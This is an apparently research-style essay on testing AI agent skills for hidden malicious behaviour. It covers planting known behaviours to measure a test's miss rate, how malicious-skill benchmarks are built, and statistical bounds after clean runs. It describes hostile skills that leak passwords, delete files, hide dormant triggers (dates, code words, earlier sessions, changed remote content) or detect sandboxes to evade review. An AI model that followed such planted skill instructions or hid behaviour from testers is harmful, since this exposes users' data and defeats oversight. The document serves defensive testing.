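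Some parts of a force-execution agent already exist. SkillDetonate gives the agent any new instruction files that a skill writes during a run. Zhao and colleagues' scanner translates written instructions into simple operations, such as reading a file or sending data. Depending on which of five models it used, it translated 92.5% to 94.5% of 400 sample steps correctly. If errors are independent, at 94% accuracy it would translate every step of a ten-step skill correctly only about 54% of the time. Zhao and colleagues checked the operations, file names and data flow, but not whether the translation preserved the conditions for each branch, which a force-execution agent would need.

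*HEXIS* (WorldBuilder013 and Li, 2026) comes closer to this. Its program converts a skill into a state machine, a set of steps connected by explicit conditions. After each step, the program checks the conditions in order and follows the first one that holds, so the model no longer chooses the next step. For the invoice skill, the model might record an invoice as "unreadable", and the program would then move to the step that asks the user.

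WorldBuilder013 and Li built HEXIS to make agents follow skills more reliably, and it raised success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points across four benchmarks and four models. HEXIS turns some of a skill's branches into separate steps. A tester could use these steps to force a branch, for example by changing the recorded result for a readable invoice to "unreadable". This would not work for instructions that HEXIS leaves as text inside a step, because the model still decides how to follow them.

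A tester also couldn't use a force-execution agent to measure how often users will meet a behaviour. If the agent copied the password file in every run, the tester would know that the skill's instructions can lead to this, but an ordinary agent might do it only half the time. And because a force-execution agent would be less likely to refuse a harmful instruction, the tester would depend more on the sandbox to contain any harm.

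Even such an agent could miss actions that no instruction spells out. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compares the commands an agent issued while following about 40 skills with the code examples in those skills. In two sets of measurements, 35% and 37% of the commands belonged to a class that appeared in none of the skill's examples. Behaviour A (deleting the working folder) is similar, because it comes from a vague line about tidying up rather than a written command. A force-execution agent could follow that line in every run but tidy up in a milder way 19 times out of 20, so the tester would still have to repeat the test.

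## Measuring what the test misses by planting known behaviour

A tester who finds nothing in a stranger's skill can't tell whether the skill is harmless or the test missed something. To measure how much the test misses, someone adds a behaviour to a clean skill and the tester runs the usual test. Each planted behaviour that the test doesn't report counts as a miss. Software researchers already check bug-finding tools this way. *EvilCoder* (2020) describes a program that automatically inserts security flaws into code, and notes that the full path to each flaw is then known.

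### How to plant a behaviour

A colleague who won't run the test should plant one behaviour in each of several clean skills and make it depend on a trigger condition, such as a certain file, a date or an earlier session. The effect should be harmless but easy to recognise, such as copying a decoy's marker into an output file. The colleague lists every condition and effect and keeps the list from the tester. The batch should also include unmodified skills, so that the tester can't assume every skill has a planted behaviour and can count false alarms.

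Before handing over the batch, the colleague supplies each condition by hand and runs the skill repeatedly to see how often the behaviour appears. Suppose the colleague adds a password leak to a calendar skill, and the leak appears in half the runs with a password file present. If the tester later misses it in five runs, the sandbox probably had no password file, because five runs with the file would almost always show the leak at least once. A behaviour that appears in only one run out of 20 should stay in the batch, with that rate noted on the list. The colleague should remove only behaviours that can't work at all, for example because a script has a typo.

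The tester then treats the batch like any other skills, with the usual number of runs and time limit, and compares the findings with the list of planted behaviours. For each miss, the trace can show whether the condition never arose, the agent ignored the instruction, the recording failed, or a reviewer wrongly cleared the effect.

Planting errors can also test the scoring alone. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) describes a benchmark for updating skills, whose scoring program caught all 48 planted errors and passed all 48 matching error-free cases. With only 48 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. The result also doesn't show whether an ordinary run would reach such errors.

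### A worked example with 40 planted behaviours

Suppose a colleague plants 40 behaviours and the tester finds 34. The test has caught 85% and missed 15%. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate, calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples, is 7% to 29%. The results by type of condition are less even:

| The condition depends on | Planted | Found | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
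| The request | 14 | 14 | 0% | 0% to 22% |
| Files and accounts | 14 | 13 | 7% | 1% to 31% |
| The date | 6 | 6 | 0% | 0% to 39% |
| An earlier session | 6 | 1 | 83% | 44% to 97% |

The test nearly always misses behaviour that depends on an earlier session, because the tester resets the sandbox after each session. The overall figure of 85% does not show this, and it depends on the mix of behaviours the colleague chose. With ten behaviours of each type and the same detection rates, the test would have caught 77%.

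The intervals for single types are wide. The test found all six behaviours that depend on the date, but its true miss rate for that type could still be as high as 39%. To bring the upper end below 10%, the test would have to find 35 out of 35 such behaviours.

Published results can hide a weakness in the same way. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, caught 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*. It caught 99.3% of the 609 that delivered malware but only three of the 33 that stole credentials. The overall rate was high mainly because most of the skills delivered malware.

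The intervals in the table also assume that the planted behaviours are independent. If the colleague makes ten of them from one template, the test may find all ten or miss all ten for the same reason. In *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests how well agents find flaws in 13 mobile applications, agents succeeded in 36 of 125 cases. Treating the cases as independent gives an interval of 22% to 37%, but allowing for the repeated use of the same applications widens it to 14% to 46%. Collections of malicious skills have similar repetition. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) contains 7,505 malicious samples but only 4,588 families with distinct structures.

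### How MalSkillBench makes its samples

A tester can save work by using a public benchmark, and MalSkillBench is the most relevant because its researchers ran the skills they generated. It contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones that the researchers treat as benign. The researchers generated 3,214 of the malicious skills, and the rest came from the ClawHub marketplace (703) and the test files of existing scanners (27).

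They classified attacks by location (code, written instructions or both), effect (15 kinds, such as stealing credentials) and the way they enter the skill. This gives 108 valid combinations. For each sample, a language model received one combination, a popular skill to use as a disguise, and examples of real malicious code or hostile prompts. The model then wrote a new skill and listed the signs that the behaviour should leave, such as a connection to a particular address.

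Next, a coding agent ran the skill in a Docker container for up to 360 seconds, using a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose and so resembled ordinary use. The skill entered the benchmark if one of the listed signs appeared, or if a second model was at least 70% confident that an expected behaviour had occurred. Otherwise, the first model received an explanation of the failure and tried again, up to three times.

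Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. An attack through written instructions also passed if the agent noticed it and refused, so a "verified" sample may not have caused harm. Two reviewers checked 300 of the accepted samples and agreed with the automatic verdict on all of them. This supports the labels of the accepted samples but doesn't show whether the others were rightly discarded.

### What the sandbox check filters out

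Without this check, a benchmark could include broken attacks and count every failure to detect them as a miss. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) applies a similar rule to ordinary software, requiring each planted bug to show up in at least one execution. But the rule also removes planted behaviour that works but rarely appears.

Suppose researchers make 100 skills whose behaviour appears in half of all runs and 100 whose behaviour appears in 5%. They run each skill once and build a benchmark from those that show the behaviour, which leaves about 50 of the first group and five of the second. A test with five runs per skill would catch 60% of the original 200, but 90% of the 55 that remain. Behaviour that depends on a missing file or a later date would never enter the benchmark.

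MalSkillBench's pass rates show this kind of selection. Attacks in code passed 94.5% of the time, attacks in written instructions 75.8%, and instructions hidden in places such as comments or invisible characters 62.5%. The researchers aimed for similar numbers of samples in each of the 108 combinations, which keeps any type from disappearing, but the samples that remain within each type are still those that were easier to trigger.

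The 543 rejected candidates can account for only part of the problem. If a tool catches 95% of the generated skills, and every rejected candidate was a working attack it would have missed, its detection rate would fall from 95% to 81%. Some candidates were probably broken, so the actual drop would be smaller.

A larger gap probably comes from how the candidates were designed. The classification has no category for trigger conditions, and each failed run led to a rewrite meant to make the behaviour appear. An instruction that waits for the last day of the month would usually fail and then lose its condition in the rewrite. Detection rates on MalSkillBench may therefore overstate how well a tool finds dormant logic. Without a trigger category, a tester who wants separate miss rates for files, dates and earlier sessions also has to label the samples first.

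Even so, a behaviour that appeared in one sandbox may be hard to trigger in another. In Li and colleagues' experiment, SkillSentry caught only 4% of the malicious MalSkillBench samples when run without its test plans. SkillSentry also requires stricter evidence, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

A colleague who plants behaviours can avoid most of this selection by supplying the condition during the check, as in the procedure above. The check then removes broken behaviours but keeps dormant ones.

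### Labelling real skills by running them

*Do Not Mention This to the User* studied real skills, so nobody knew beforehand what they contained. The researchers scanned the files of 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and ran only the 4,287 that matched. Each skill received three to five runs with different inputs, including typical, unusual and hostile requests, and a time limit of 60 seconds. The runs raised alarms for 762 skills. Two researchers reviewed the traces and code for these and labelled 157 malicious, using that label only if both considered it at least probable.

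This procedure is much better at avoiding false accusations than at finding rare behaviour. If a harmful act appears in 5% of runs, even five runs have only a 23% chance of showing it. Behaviour that takes more than a minute to appear, or that needs a second session, would usually stay hidden.

The researchers also reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates that they had not confirmed as malicious. They judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers, 4.9% were legitimate security tools and 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions. If 93.2% holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, about 3,850 skills contain dormant malicious logic, compared with the 157 confirmed as malicious. But elsewhere they describe the number of dormant threats as unknown. That seems the safer conclusion, because the suspicious patterns include ordinary actions such as reading an access key from the settings, and a conditional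 branch that didn't run isn't necessarily harmful.

To test the pipeline's accuracy, the researchers used 150 benign skills and 150 malicious ones, but they drew the malicious ones from the 157 that the pipeline had already confirmed. The test can therefore measure false alarms but not how much harmful behaviour the pipeline misses.

Other studies select their samples in similar ways. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) runs a skill only if two earlier checks have flagged it. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), a model that read each skill in full caught 81 of 131 confirmed malicious skills. A new method caught 109, including all 50 that the first missed. Together, the two caught all 131, which suggests that skills both missed never entered the set.

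Published labels can also turn out to be wrong, and the skills in a collection can become unavailable. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) uses MalWild, a dataset of 157 skills that appears to be the same collection. All 157 were labelled "malicious", but a later human review found that some were benign. A tool that correctly cleared one of those benign skills would be counted as missing a malicious one. *SafeClaw-R* (2026) tried to collect the 157 skills from their original links, but only 49 were still available.

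A tester can also look for misses by reading skills that passed. Pandey and colleagues drew 140 skills at random from those their scan had judged benign, and reviewers read every file. The reviewers found no missed threats, so with 95% confidence, less than about 2.1% of the skills judged benign were malicious.

If 2.1% of the roughly 6,000 listings that the scan judged benign were malicious, the scan would have missed about 126 malicious skills. It called 206 malicious, so the share of malicious skills it missed would be much higher than 2.1%. Reading skills, unlike planting behaviour in them, doesn't require anyone to guess what a hostile author might do.

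### What planted behaviour can stand for

The main objection to planting is that the behaviours reflect what their makers imagined. A colleague might plant behaviours that depend on files, dates or earlier sessions, while a hostile author may use a condition nobody on the team has considered. Chen and colleagues made 199 of the 266 malicious samples in *SkillsMetric* by inserting attacks into real harmless skills. They covered 16 types of attack at three levels of difficulty, but still describe the result as a lower bound on how hard detection can be.

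Using only real malicious skills would not solve this. In MalSkillBench's collection from ClawHub, 86.3% of the skills used the same trick of requiring the user or agent to install a fake program first, and two accounts published 81% of them. A test could do very well on such a collection and still miss most other attacks.

Real cases are more useful as a source of trigger conditions. One skill in *Do Not Mention This to the User* downloads a second program only if it has administrator rights, the machine's name suggests a live business system, and the time is outside working hours. Two others wait for a code word. A colleague can copy these conditions and attach a harmless effect to them. The colleague should also make new samples for each round of testing, because a tester may recognise old ones and a tool may have been tuned to a public benchmark.

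Planted behaviours can be useful without representing every attack. In the worked example, the test missed five of six behaviours that depended on an earlier session, so it has a gap that any skill author could exploit. If real authors hide such behaviour at least as well as the colleague did, the measured miss rate is a lower limit on the real one, apart from sampling error. If their attacks are cruder and easier to find, the real miss rate could be lower. Without planted behaviours, the tester would have no estimate of the miss rate for this type of behaviour and might not notice the gap.

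The tester can then change the test, for example by running two sessions before each reset, and run both the old and new versions on a new set of planted behaviours to see whether the change helped. This comparison depends less than the miss rate does on how closely the planted behaviours resemble real attacks.

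## What a clean result does and does not bound

Planted behaviours show how often a test misses something a colleague has hidden. With a stranger's skill, the tester may have only a series of runs in which no harm appeared. From such a series, the tester can calculate how high a behaviour's per-run probability (p) could plausibly be, but can't prove that p is zero.

### The limit after a series of clean runs

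The calculation uses the planning formula in reverse. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which n independent runs would have exactly a 5% chance of all missing the behaviour:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true p were above the limit, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of getting n clean runs. With many runs, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

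| Clean runs | 95% upper limit | 3/n | Occurrences in 100,000 uses at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 45,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 14,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 5% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 |

Medical researchers call the 3/n shortcut the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a particular side effect. The exact formula is better for smaller tests.

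The limit is an upper bound on p, not an estimate of it. After 20 clean runs of the invented invoice skill, the limit for behaviour A (deleting the working folder) is 14%, although the true rate is 5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

A tester who wants more than 95% confidence can replace 0.05 in the formula with a smaller number. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends flexibility in the confidence level for small medical studies. At 99% confidence, which uses 0.01, 300 clean runs give a limit of 1.5%. AgentAssay's limit after 20 clean runs is 16%, slightly higher than the formula's, because its interval splits the 5% chance of error between its two ends.

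A limit of 1% may be good enough for one careful user but far too high for a popular skill, since 100,000 uses could still mean about 1,000 deletions. Lowering the limit to one deletion in 100,000 uses would take about 300,000 clean runs. At the 153 seconds per skill that Ji and colleagues' detector took, those runs would occupy one sandbox for about a year and a half.

The formula also assumes that the tester notices every occurrence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a skill test detects only half of all leaks, 300 clean runs support an upper limit of 2% on the leak rate, rather than 1%.

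### Runs that resemble one another

Suppose a tester runs ten tasks ten times each and sees no harm. Treating these as 100 independent runs gives an upper limit of 3% on the rate of harm. But if a harmful behaviour depends on something in the task, ten runs of a task without it provide little more evidence than one run.

The effective number of runs is the number of independent runs that would give an equally precise average. For M tasks with N repeats each, it follows from the variance formula of Milletarì and Kundu:

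effective runs = M × N / (1 + (N − 1) × ICC)

With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5, half the variation comes from differences between tasks. The 100 runs then count as about 18 independent runs (100 / 5.5), and the limit rises to 15%.

| Assumed ICC | Effective runs out of 100 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 27 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.77 | 13 | 21% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

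A concrete example gives the same 15% limit. Suppose 26% of all possible tasks trigger a behaviour in 57% of their runs, and the other tasks never trigger it. The behaviour then appears in 15% of runs overall, and the ICC is 0.5. Ten randomly chosen tasks still have a 5% chance of including none that trigger it, however often the tester repeats them. The limit depends somewhat on how the rates vary across tasks. If they vary smoothly (following a beta distribution) with the same ICC, it is about 10%.

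A tester who has seen no harm can't measure the ICC for that harm, because every run had the same outcome and there is no variation to divide between tasks and repeats. The tester has to assume a value. Mustahsan and colleagues measured values from 0.30 to 0.77, but for correct answers to questions, not for harmful acts. The ICC can also differ between behaviours of the same skill. For the invoice skill, it is 0 for behaviour A and about 0.5 for behaviour B (the password leak) when each task has its own ordinary environment. The ICC for behaviour B would be 1 if the agent leaked a password every time it found one.

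A cautious tester can therefore assume an ICC of 1 and count tasks instead of runs. Running 100 different tasks once each is better still, because it gives the 3% limit without any assumption about the ICC, as long as the tester draws the tasks independently.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine a different kind of similarity, in which each result depends on the one before. Their model uses the overall chance of a failure and the chance of a failure right after another failure. Suppose an agent deletes the folder in 5% of runs overall, but in half of the runs that come right after a deletion. Deletions then come in clusters with long gaps between them, so the chance of seeing none in 59 runs is 20%, compared with 5% if the runs were independent. If every deletion is followed by another,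 all the runs have the same result, and the chance of seeing no deletions is 95% for any number of runs.

Salako and Zhao also calculate the least confidence that a sceptical assessor could justify. If the assessor gives even a 5% probability to this kind of clustering, that confidence rises at first as clean tests accumulate, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. It falls because a very long clean series may mean that the tests are too easy or the checker cannot recognise a failure, rather than that the software is reliable. The calculation deliberately makes the worst assumptions that the assessor's beliefs allow, so the fall is a risk to consider, not a prediction.

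A follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, finds that a test with some failures can occasionally justify more confidence than a test with none, possibly because isolated failures show that the results aren't fully correlated and that the checker works. Someone testing a skill can get part of this benefit by including a few runs of a skill known to cause harm. If the test doesn't flag those runs, its clean runs are only weak evidence of safety.

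### The chance that the next run shows something new

So far, the tester has known which behaviour to look for, but other estimates deal with behaviour that nobody has listed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares software testing with a survey of insects in a rainforest. Biologists can't count the species they have never caught, but if many species appear only once in a sample, the next catch may well be a new species.

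The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the sample size. For a skill, the species are distinct effects, such as creating a supplier folder or contacting a certain address. If six effects each appeared in only one of 200 runs, the estimated chance that the next run shows a new effect is 6/200, or 3%.

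To see why this works, suppose the tester compares each of the 200 runs with the other 199. If the six effects came from six different runs, six runs contain something the others lack. The next run comes from the same process, so it should have about the same chance, 6 in 200, of containing something new. At that rate, the tester can expect a new effect after about 33 more runs.

Böhme's main example is a week-long test of a program that reads JPEG images. The fuzzer AFL generated the inputs, and the species were paths through the program. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was 8 in 10 million. Böhme uses this estimate as an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input reveals a flaw when none has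 appeared so far. It is an upper bound because an undiscovered flaw would count as something new, but most new paths are harmless.

In the skill example, the 3% includes harmless new effects. For harm that the tester can recognise, the zero-sighting limit is lower, at 1.5% after 200 clean runs. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue testing. If new effects are still appearing, the tester hasn't seen the skill's full range of behaviour, and each new effect needs checking against the task and the documentation.

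With only six effects seen once, the estimate is also rough. Chance could easily have produced three or ten, which would give 1.5% or 5%. If every effect has appeared at least twice, the estimate is zero, but a new effect is still possible. The estimate also depends on what counts as a distinct effect. If every new file name counts as one, almost every run will contain a new effect.

Another problem is that new things often arrive together, as Lee and Böhme (2025) point out in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. In their illustration, the 100th run enters a rarely used part of a program and executes about 1,000 pieces of code for the first time. The number of pieces seen exactly once rises from 4 to 1,021, so the Good-Turing estimate rises from 4% to 1,021%, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once, which gives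 three runs and an estimate of 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

The same correction is easy to make for a skill. If four of the six effects seen once came from a single run with a strange invoice, only three runs contain such an effect, and the estimate falls from 3% to 1.5%.

### When earlier results decide the next test

These estimates assume that all the runs come from one unchanging process. The fuzzer AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps inputs that reached new code and builds later inputs from them. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, show that this makes the chance of finding a particular error rise during the test. Standard estimates use data from earlier runs, when the fuzzer was less likely to find the error, so they substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer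 who relied on them might need a test many times longer to reach the estimated level of risk.

Böhme's JPEG test may be a mild example. After 24 hours, the counts implied that AFL could reach about 5,200 paths in total and had already found 98% of them. By the end of the week, it had found 5,392, more than the estimated total.

Skill testers adapt too. They notice that no run has reached the rule about duplicate invoice numbers and put two invoices with the same number in the next inbox, or they add a decoy after reading a suspicious line. This is the right way to look for harm, but it makes the estimates unreliable. If 150 ordinary runs show nothing new and the tester then adds a password file, the chance of a new effect rises by an amount that can't be estimated from those runs.

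The tester can solve this by using one batch of runs to search for harm and another to calculate the limits. The search can change direction as often as necessary, while the second batch's tasks and number of runs are fixed in advance. Harm found in either batch counts as a finding, but clean search runs don't add to the n in the formula. The tester should still list the conditions that the search covered.

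### Forecasting from small probabilities

The zero-sighting limit applies to an average over requests. Most of the harm to users may come from a few unusual requests that a small test is unlikely to include. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad the worst requests in a much larger set will be.

One way to forecast rare failures is to measure the probability that each request in a small set produces the unwanted behaviour, even when a single ordinary answer would look clean, and then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to larger sets. The model used for this assumes that the negative logarithm of the worst request's probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of ten requests has a 1% chance of causing a deletion, and the worst of 100 has a 5% chance.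 The negative logarithms are 4.6 and 3.0, so the factor is 0.65. The model then predicts 14% for the worst of 1,000 requests and 28% for the worst of 10,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their tests of this kind, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

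A factor of ten is a wide margin for someone deciding whether to install a skill, since a true risk of 1% could appear as 0.1% or 10%. The measurements are also much harder to make for an agent. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probability of a particular text directly from the model. A skill tester can't do this, because a deletion may follow dozens of model choices and tool results. The tester would have to continue each of 100 tasks from a saved state perhaps 100 times, or 10,000 continuations in total. If none of them showed a deletion, the tester would have no trend to extrapolate.

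The method therefore suits a behaviour that testers already see occasionally. It could help a skill's author judge whether a deletion that appears in 1% of runs on the worst test task would be much more common on some users' tasks.

### The limits of proving very high reliability

Two 1993 papers from safety engineering remain the standard account of how little a clean test can prove. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider aircraft software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

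Butler and Finelli also ask whether engineers could find and fix bugs for a while and then extrapolate the improvement. This doesn't help much, because the remaining bugs become steadily harder to find. In one of their examples, finding the last bug engineers had to remove would take about 340,000 years.

Few skills need that level of reliability, but even a modest target can require many runs. If the firm wants at most a 1% chance of losing any files in a year of 250 uses, the probability of losing files in each run must be below 0.004%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 75,000 clean runs, which is more than four months of testing in one sandbox at 153 seconds per run.

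Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, ask how long software that has run without failure will continue to do so. For an observer with no earlier beliefs about the failure rate, the chance of surviving a further time t after a clean period t₀ is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After any clean period, the software thus has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. Counting runs instead of hours, 300 clean runs give a 300/550 chance, or 55%, that the next 250 uses will be clean, which leaves the firm a 45% chance of at least one deletion in the first year. If the failure rate were at the zero-sighting limit of 1%, that chance would be 92%. The figures differ because 92% is based on the highest rate the limit allows, while 45% is an average over all the rates that remain plausible. The formula also assumes that the failure rate is above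 zero, so it overstates the risk for a skill that doesn't have the fault.

Evidence from outside the test, such as the author's record, can raise confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other knowledge should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an author with ten sound skills, this gives about 92%. But the formula assumes the next product is similar to the earlier ones, and a hostile author can build a reputation with ten harmless skills before releasing a harmful one.

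Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Skill users can remove the capability that would cause the harm, an option aircraft engineers often lack. If the host agent has no network access, it can't send a password to an outside server, whatever the per-run probability would otherwise be. For rare but serious harm, restricting permissions is usually more practical than collecting tens of thousands of clean runs.

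### Conditions that the test never supplied

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases that represent the inputs users will provide. Böhme's estimates hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same source. Milletarì and Kundu likewise point out that more attempts by an agent can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

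For dormant logic such as the password leak, a thousand clean runs without a password file put an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate in runs without such a file, but no limit on the rate in runs with one. *Reachable Coverage*, by Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, gives the equivalent rule for ordinary software, that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach.

Accidental faults arise independently of the test plan, so a tester who draws tasks from real work will meet their trigger conditions about as often as users do. But a hostile author can choose a condition because testers are unlikely to supply it, such as a code word, a date after the review, or a server response that changes once the skill is popular. Past runs then give no indication of later behavior. A skill used 100,000 times a year at an even rate is used about 270 times a day. If it steals passwords on only one day,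 it could affect all of that day's uses after a year of clean results.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a partial answer for fuzzing, in which an assessor estimates the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources will find a flaw the assessor missed. This is reasonable when both are searching for accidental flaws in someone else's program, but the author of a malicious skill already knows the trigger and doesn't need to search. The estimate may still be useful when the threat is an outsider looking for a weakness in an honestly written skill.

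No number of ordinary runs can put an upper bound on the probability of a behaviour whose condition never arose. A clean test still has value, because the tester can state exactly which conditions the results cover and reduce the number of places where other conditions could go unnoticed.

### A separate limit for each condition

Drug researchers already apply the rule of three to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. A skill tester can likewise calculate a separate limit for each condition, such as runs with a password file or runs at the end of the month. With 50 clean runs under each of six conditions, each limit is 5.8%. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the six is too low can reach about 26%. To be 95% confident that all six limits hold, the tester can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/6, which raises each limit to 9.1%.

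Separate limits also show how much an untested condition matters. Suppose the tester has 1,000 clean runs without a password file and has done no runs with one, and 2% of the firm's environments contain such a file. In the worst case, the leak happens in every run with the file and in 0.3% of the others, so the overall rate is at most 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.003, or 2.3%. Almost all of this comes from the untested 2%, so runs with the file would do the most to lower the limit. If the tester added 59 runs with a decoy file and all were clean, the overall limit would fall to about 0.4%.

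This calculation depends on the share of real environments in which the condition holds. If the skill's author controls the condition, such as a server response, that share could be zero today and 100% tomorrow, so the tester should report the condition without averaging over it.

### Narrowing where behaviour can hide

A hidden condition may be in a script, in the written instructions, or in content that the skill fetches, and it leaves different evidence in each place.

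If a script runs some code only when it sees a code word, that code will stay unexecuted in every ordinary run. A coverage report will list it, and the tester can read it or call it directly. The script's author can try to avoid leaving unexecuted code, for example by calculating a destination address from the date without a branch, but someone reading the script may notice the odd calculation. For fetched content, the tester can block the download, or save a copy and allow only that version.

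Written instructions are harder to check because a vague line can hide a condition that no tool would list. For example, "account records" in the invoice skill doesn't look like a reference to passwords. A skill may also behave well because it detects the sandbox. These gaps remain after a careful test, but they are much smaller than the set of all imaginable triggers.

A test's measured miss rate can be used to estimate how much a clean result lowers the chance that a skill is malicious. Suppose one skill in 300 is malicious, as in ESET's survey, and the test misses 15% of malicious skills, as in the example with 40 planted behaviours. After a clean result, the chance that the skill is malicious falls to about one in 2,000. But the same test missed five out of six planted behaviours that depended on an earlier session. If all malicious skills were of that kind, the chance would fall only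 to about one in 360. The one-in-2,000 figure is therefore reassuring only if real attacks resemble the planted ones, including in their mix of conditions.

### What the tester should report

*Assurances in Software Testing* recommends that a security certificate state the conditions under which its guarantees hold. Stating them for a skill takes about a page. The following invented report is for a new version of the invoice skill. The author has rewritten the line about tidying up, removed the line about account records, and added an instruction to upload the summary if the firm's accounting service is connected.

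| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Skill | Version 2, with a digital fingerprint of every file |
| Host agent | Program version, full model ID, settings, permissions and other installed skills |
| Dates | First and last run, and the sandbox's clock settings |
| What counted as harm | Deleting user files, exposing a decoy, or any effect beyond the request and the skill's documentation |
| Ordinary inboxes | 300 tasks, one usable run each, no harm: limit 1% |
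| Decoy password file present | 60 tasks, one usable run each, no harm: limit 5% |
| Last day of the month | 60 tasks, one usable run each, no harm: limit 5% |
| Two sessions before each reset | 20 tasks, one usable run each, no harm: limit 14% |
| Broken runs | 11, all caused by provider errors and repeated |
| Coverage | 9 of 10 instructions reached, and all branches of the script |
| Unresolved | Uploading the summary: no test account or stand-in service available |
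| Verdict | Unresolved |

The verdict is "unresolved" despite 440 clean runs because none of them reached the upload instruction, which needs a test because it sends the firm's data to an outside service. A firm that doesn't use the accounting service might reasonably install the skill anyway, provided it blocks the connection. A firm that needs the connection would have to wait for the missing test. A one-word verdict such as "safe" wouldn't show that the decision depends on how the firm will use the skill.

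Each group contains separate tasks with one run apiece, so calculating the limits requires no assumption about the ICC. If the tester had repeated tasks, the report would need to give the number of tasks, the number of repeats and the assumed ICC. In either case, the report should give the number of runs that reached each instruction. If only 40 of the 300 ordinary inboxes contained a foreign invoice, the limit for harm involving foreign invoices is 7%, not 1%. If the tester has measured miss rates with planted behaviours, the report should also give those rates for each type of condition.

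If no run deletes a user's file in 300 ordinary tasks, the evidence supports reporting that the deletion rate in similar tasks is probably below 1%, but not that the skill never deletes files.

### What ends the report's validity

The limits apply only to the configuration that the tester ran. Milletarì and Kundu define an agent's success rate for one fixed configuration of the model, the program around it and the environment. If the user switches to another model, the old runs no longer limit the new rate, because the clean result may have come from the old model's cautious behavior. Provider updates can also change the rate, so the report needs to give the dates of the runs.

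An edit to the skill has the same effect, even if it only repairs a fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. A tester with 300 clean runs of the old version and 60 of the new one can claim a limit of 5% for the new version, not the 0.8% that 360 runs would give. But if a script's fingerprint hasn't changed, the results of calling it directly still hold for the same inputs and environment, because no model takes part.

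Remote content can change while every file in the package stays the same. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports a June 2026 demonstration in which the content behind a skill's outside link could change after the skill passed review. For a skill that fetches instructions or code, the report should therefore include a fingerprint of what the server sent during the test, so that the user can allow only that version. If this isn't possible, the remote content should stay on the list of unresolved items, however many runs come back clean.

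A change in how people use the skill can also make a limit outdated. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If the firm starts keeping password files in its project folders, the share of environments with one might rise from 2% to 20%. The separate limit for runs with a password file would still hold, but the firm would have to recalculate its overall risk.

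A tester can prepare for such changes by saving the tasks, decoys, sandbox image and scoring rules with the report. Repeating the fixed batch then takes mostly computing time. Searching for new trigger conditions takes more human work, and after an edit the tester should start that search by comparing the old and new files.
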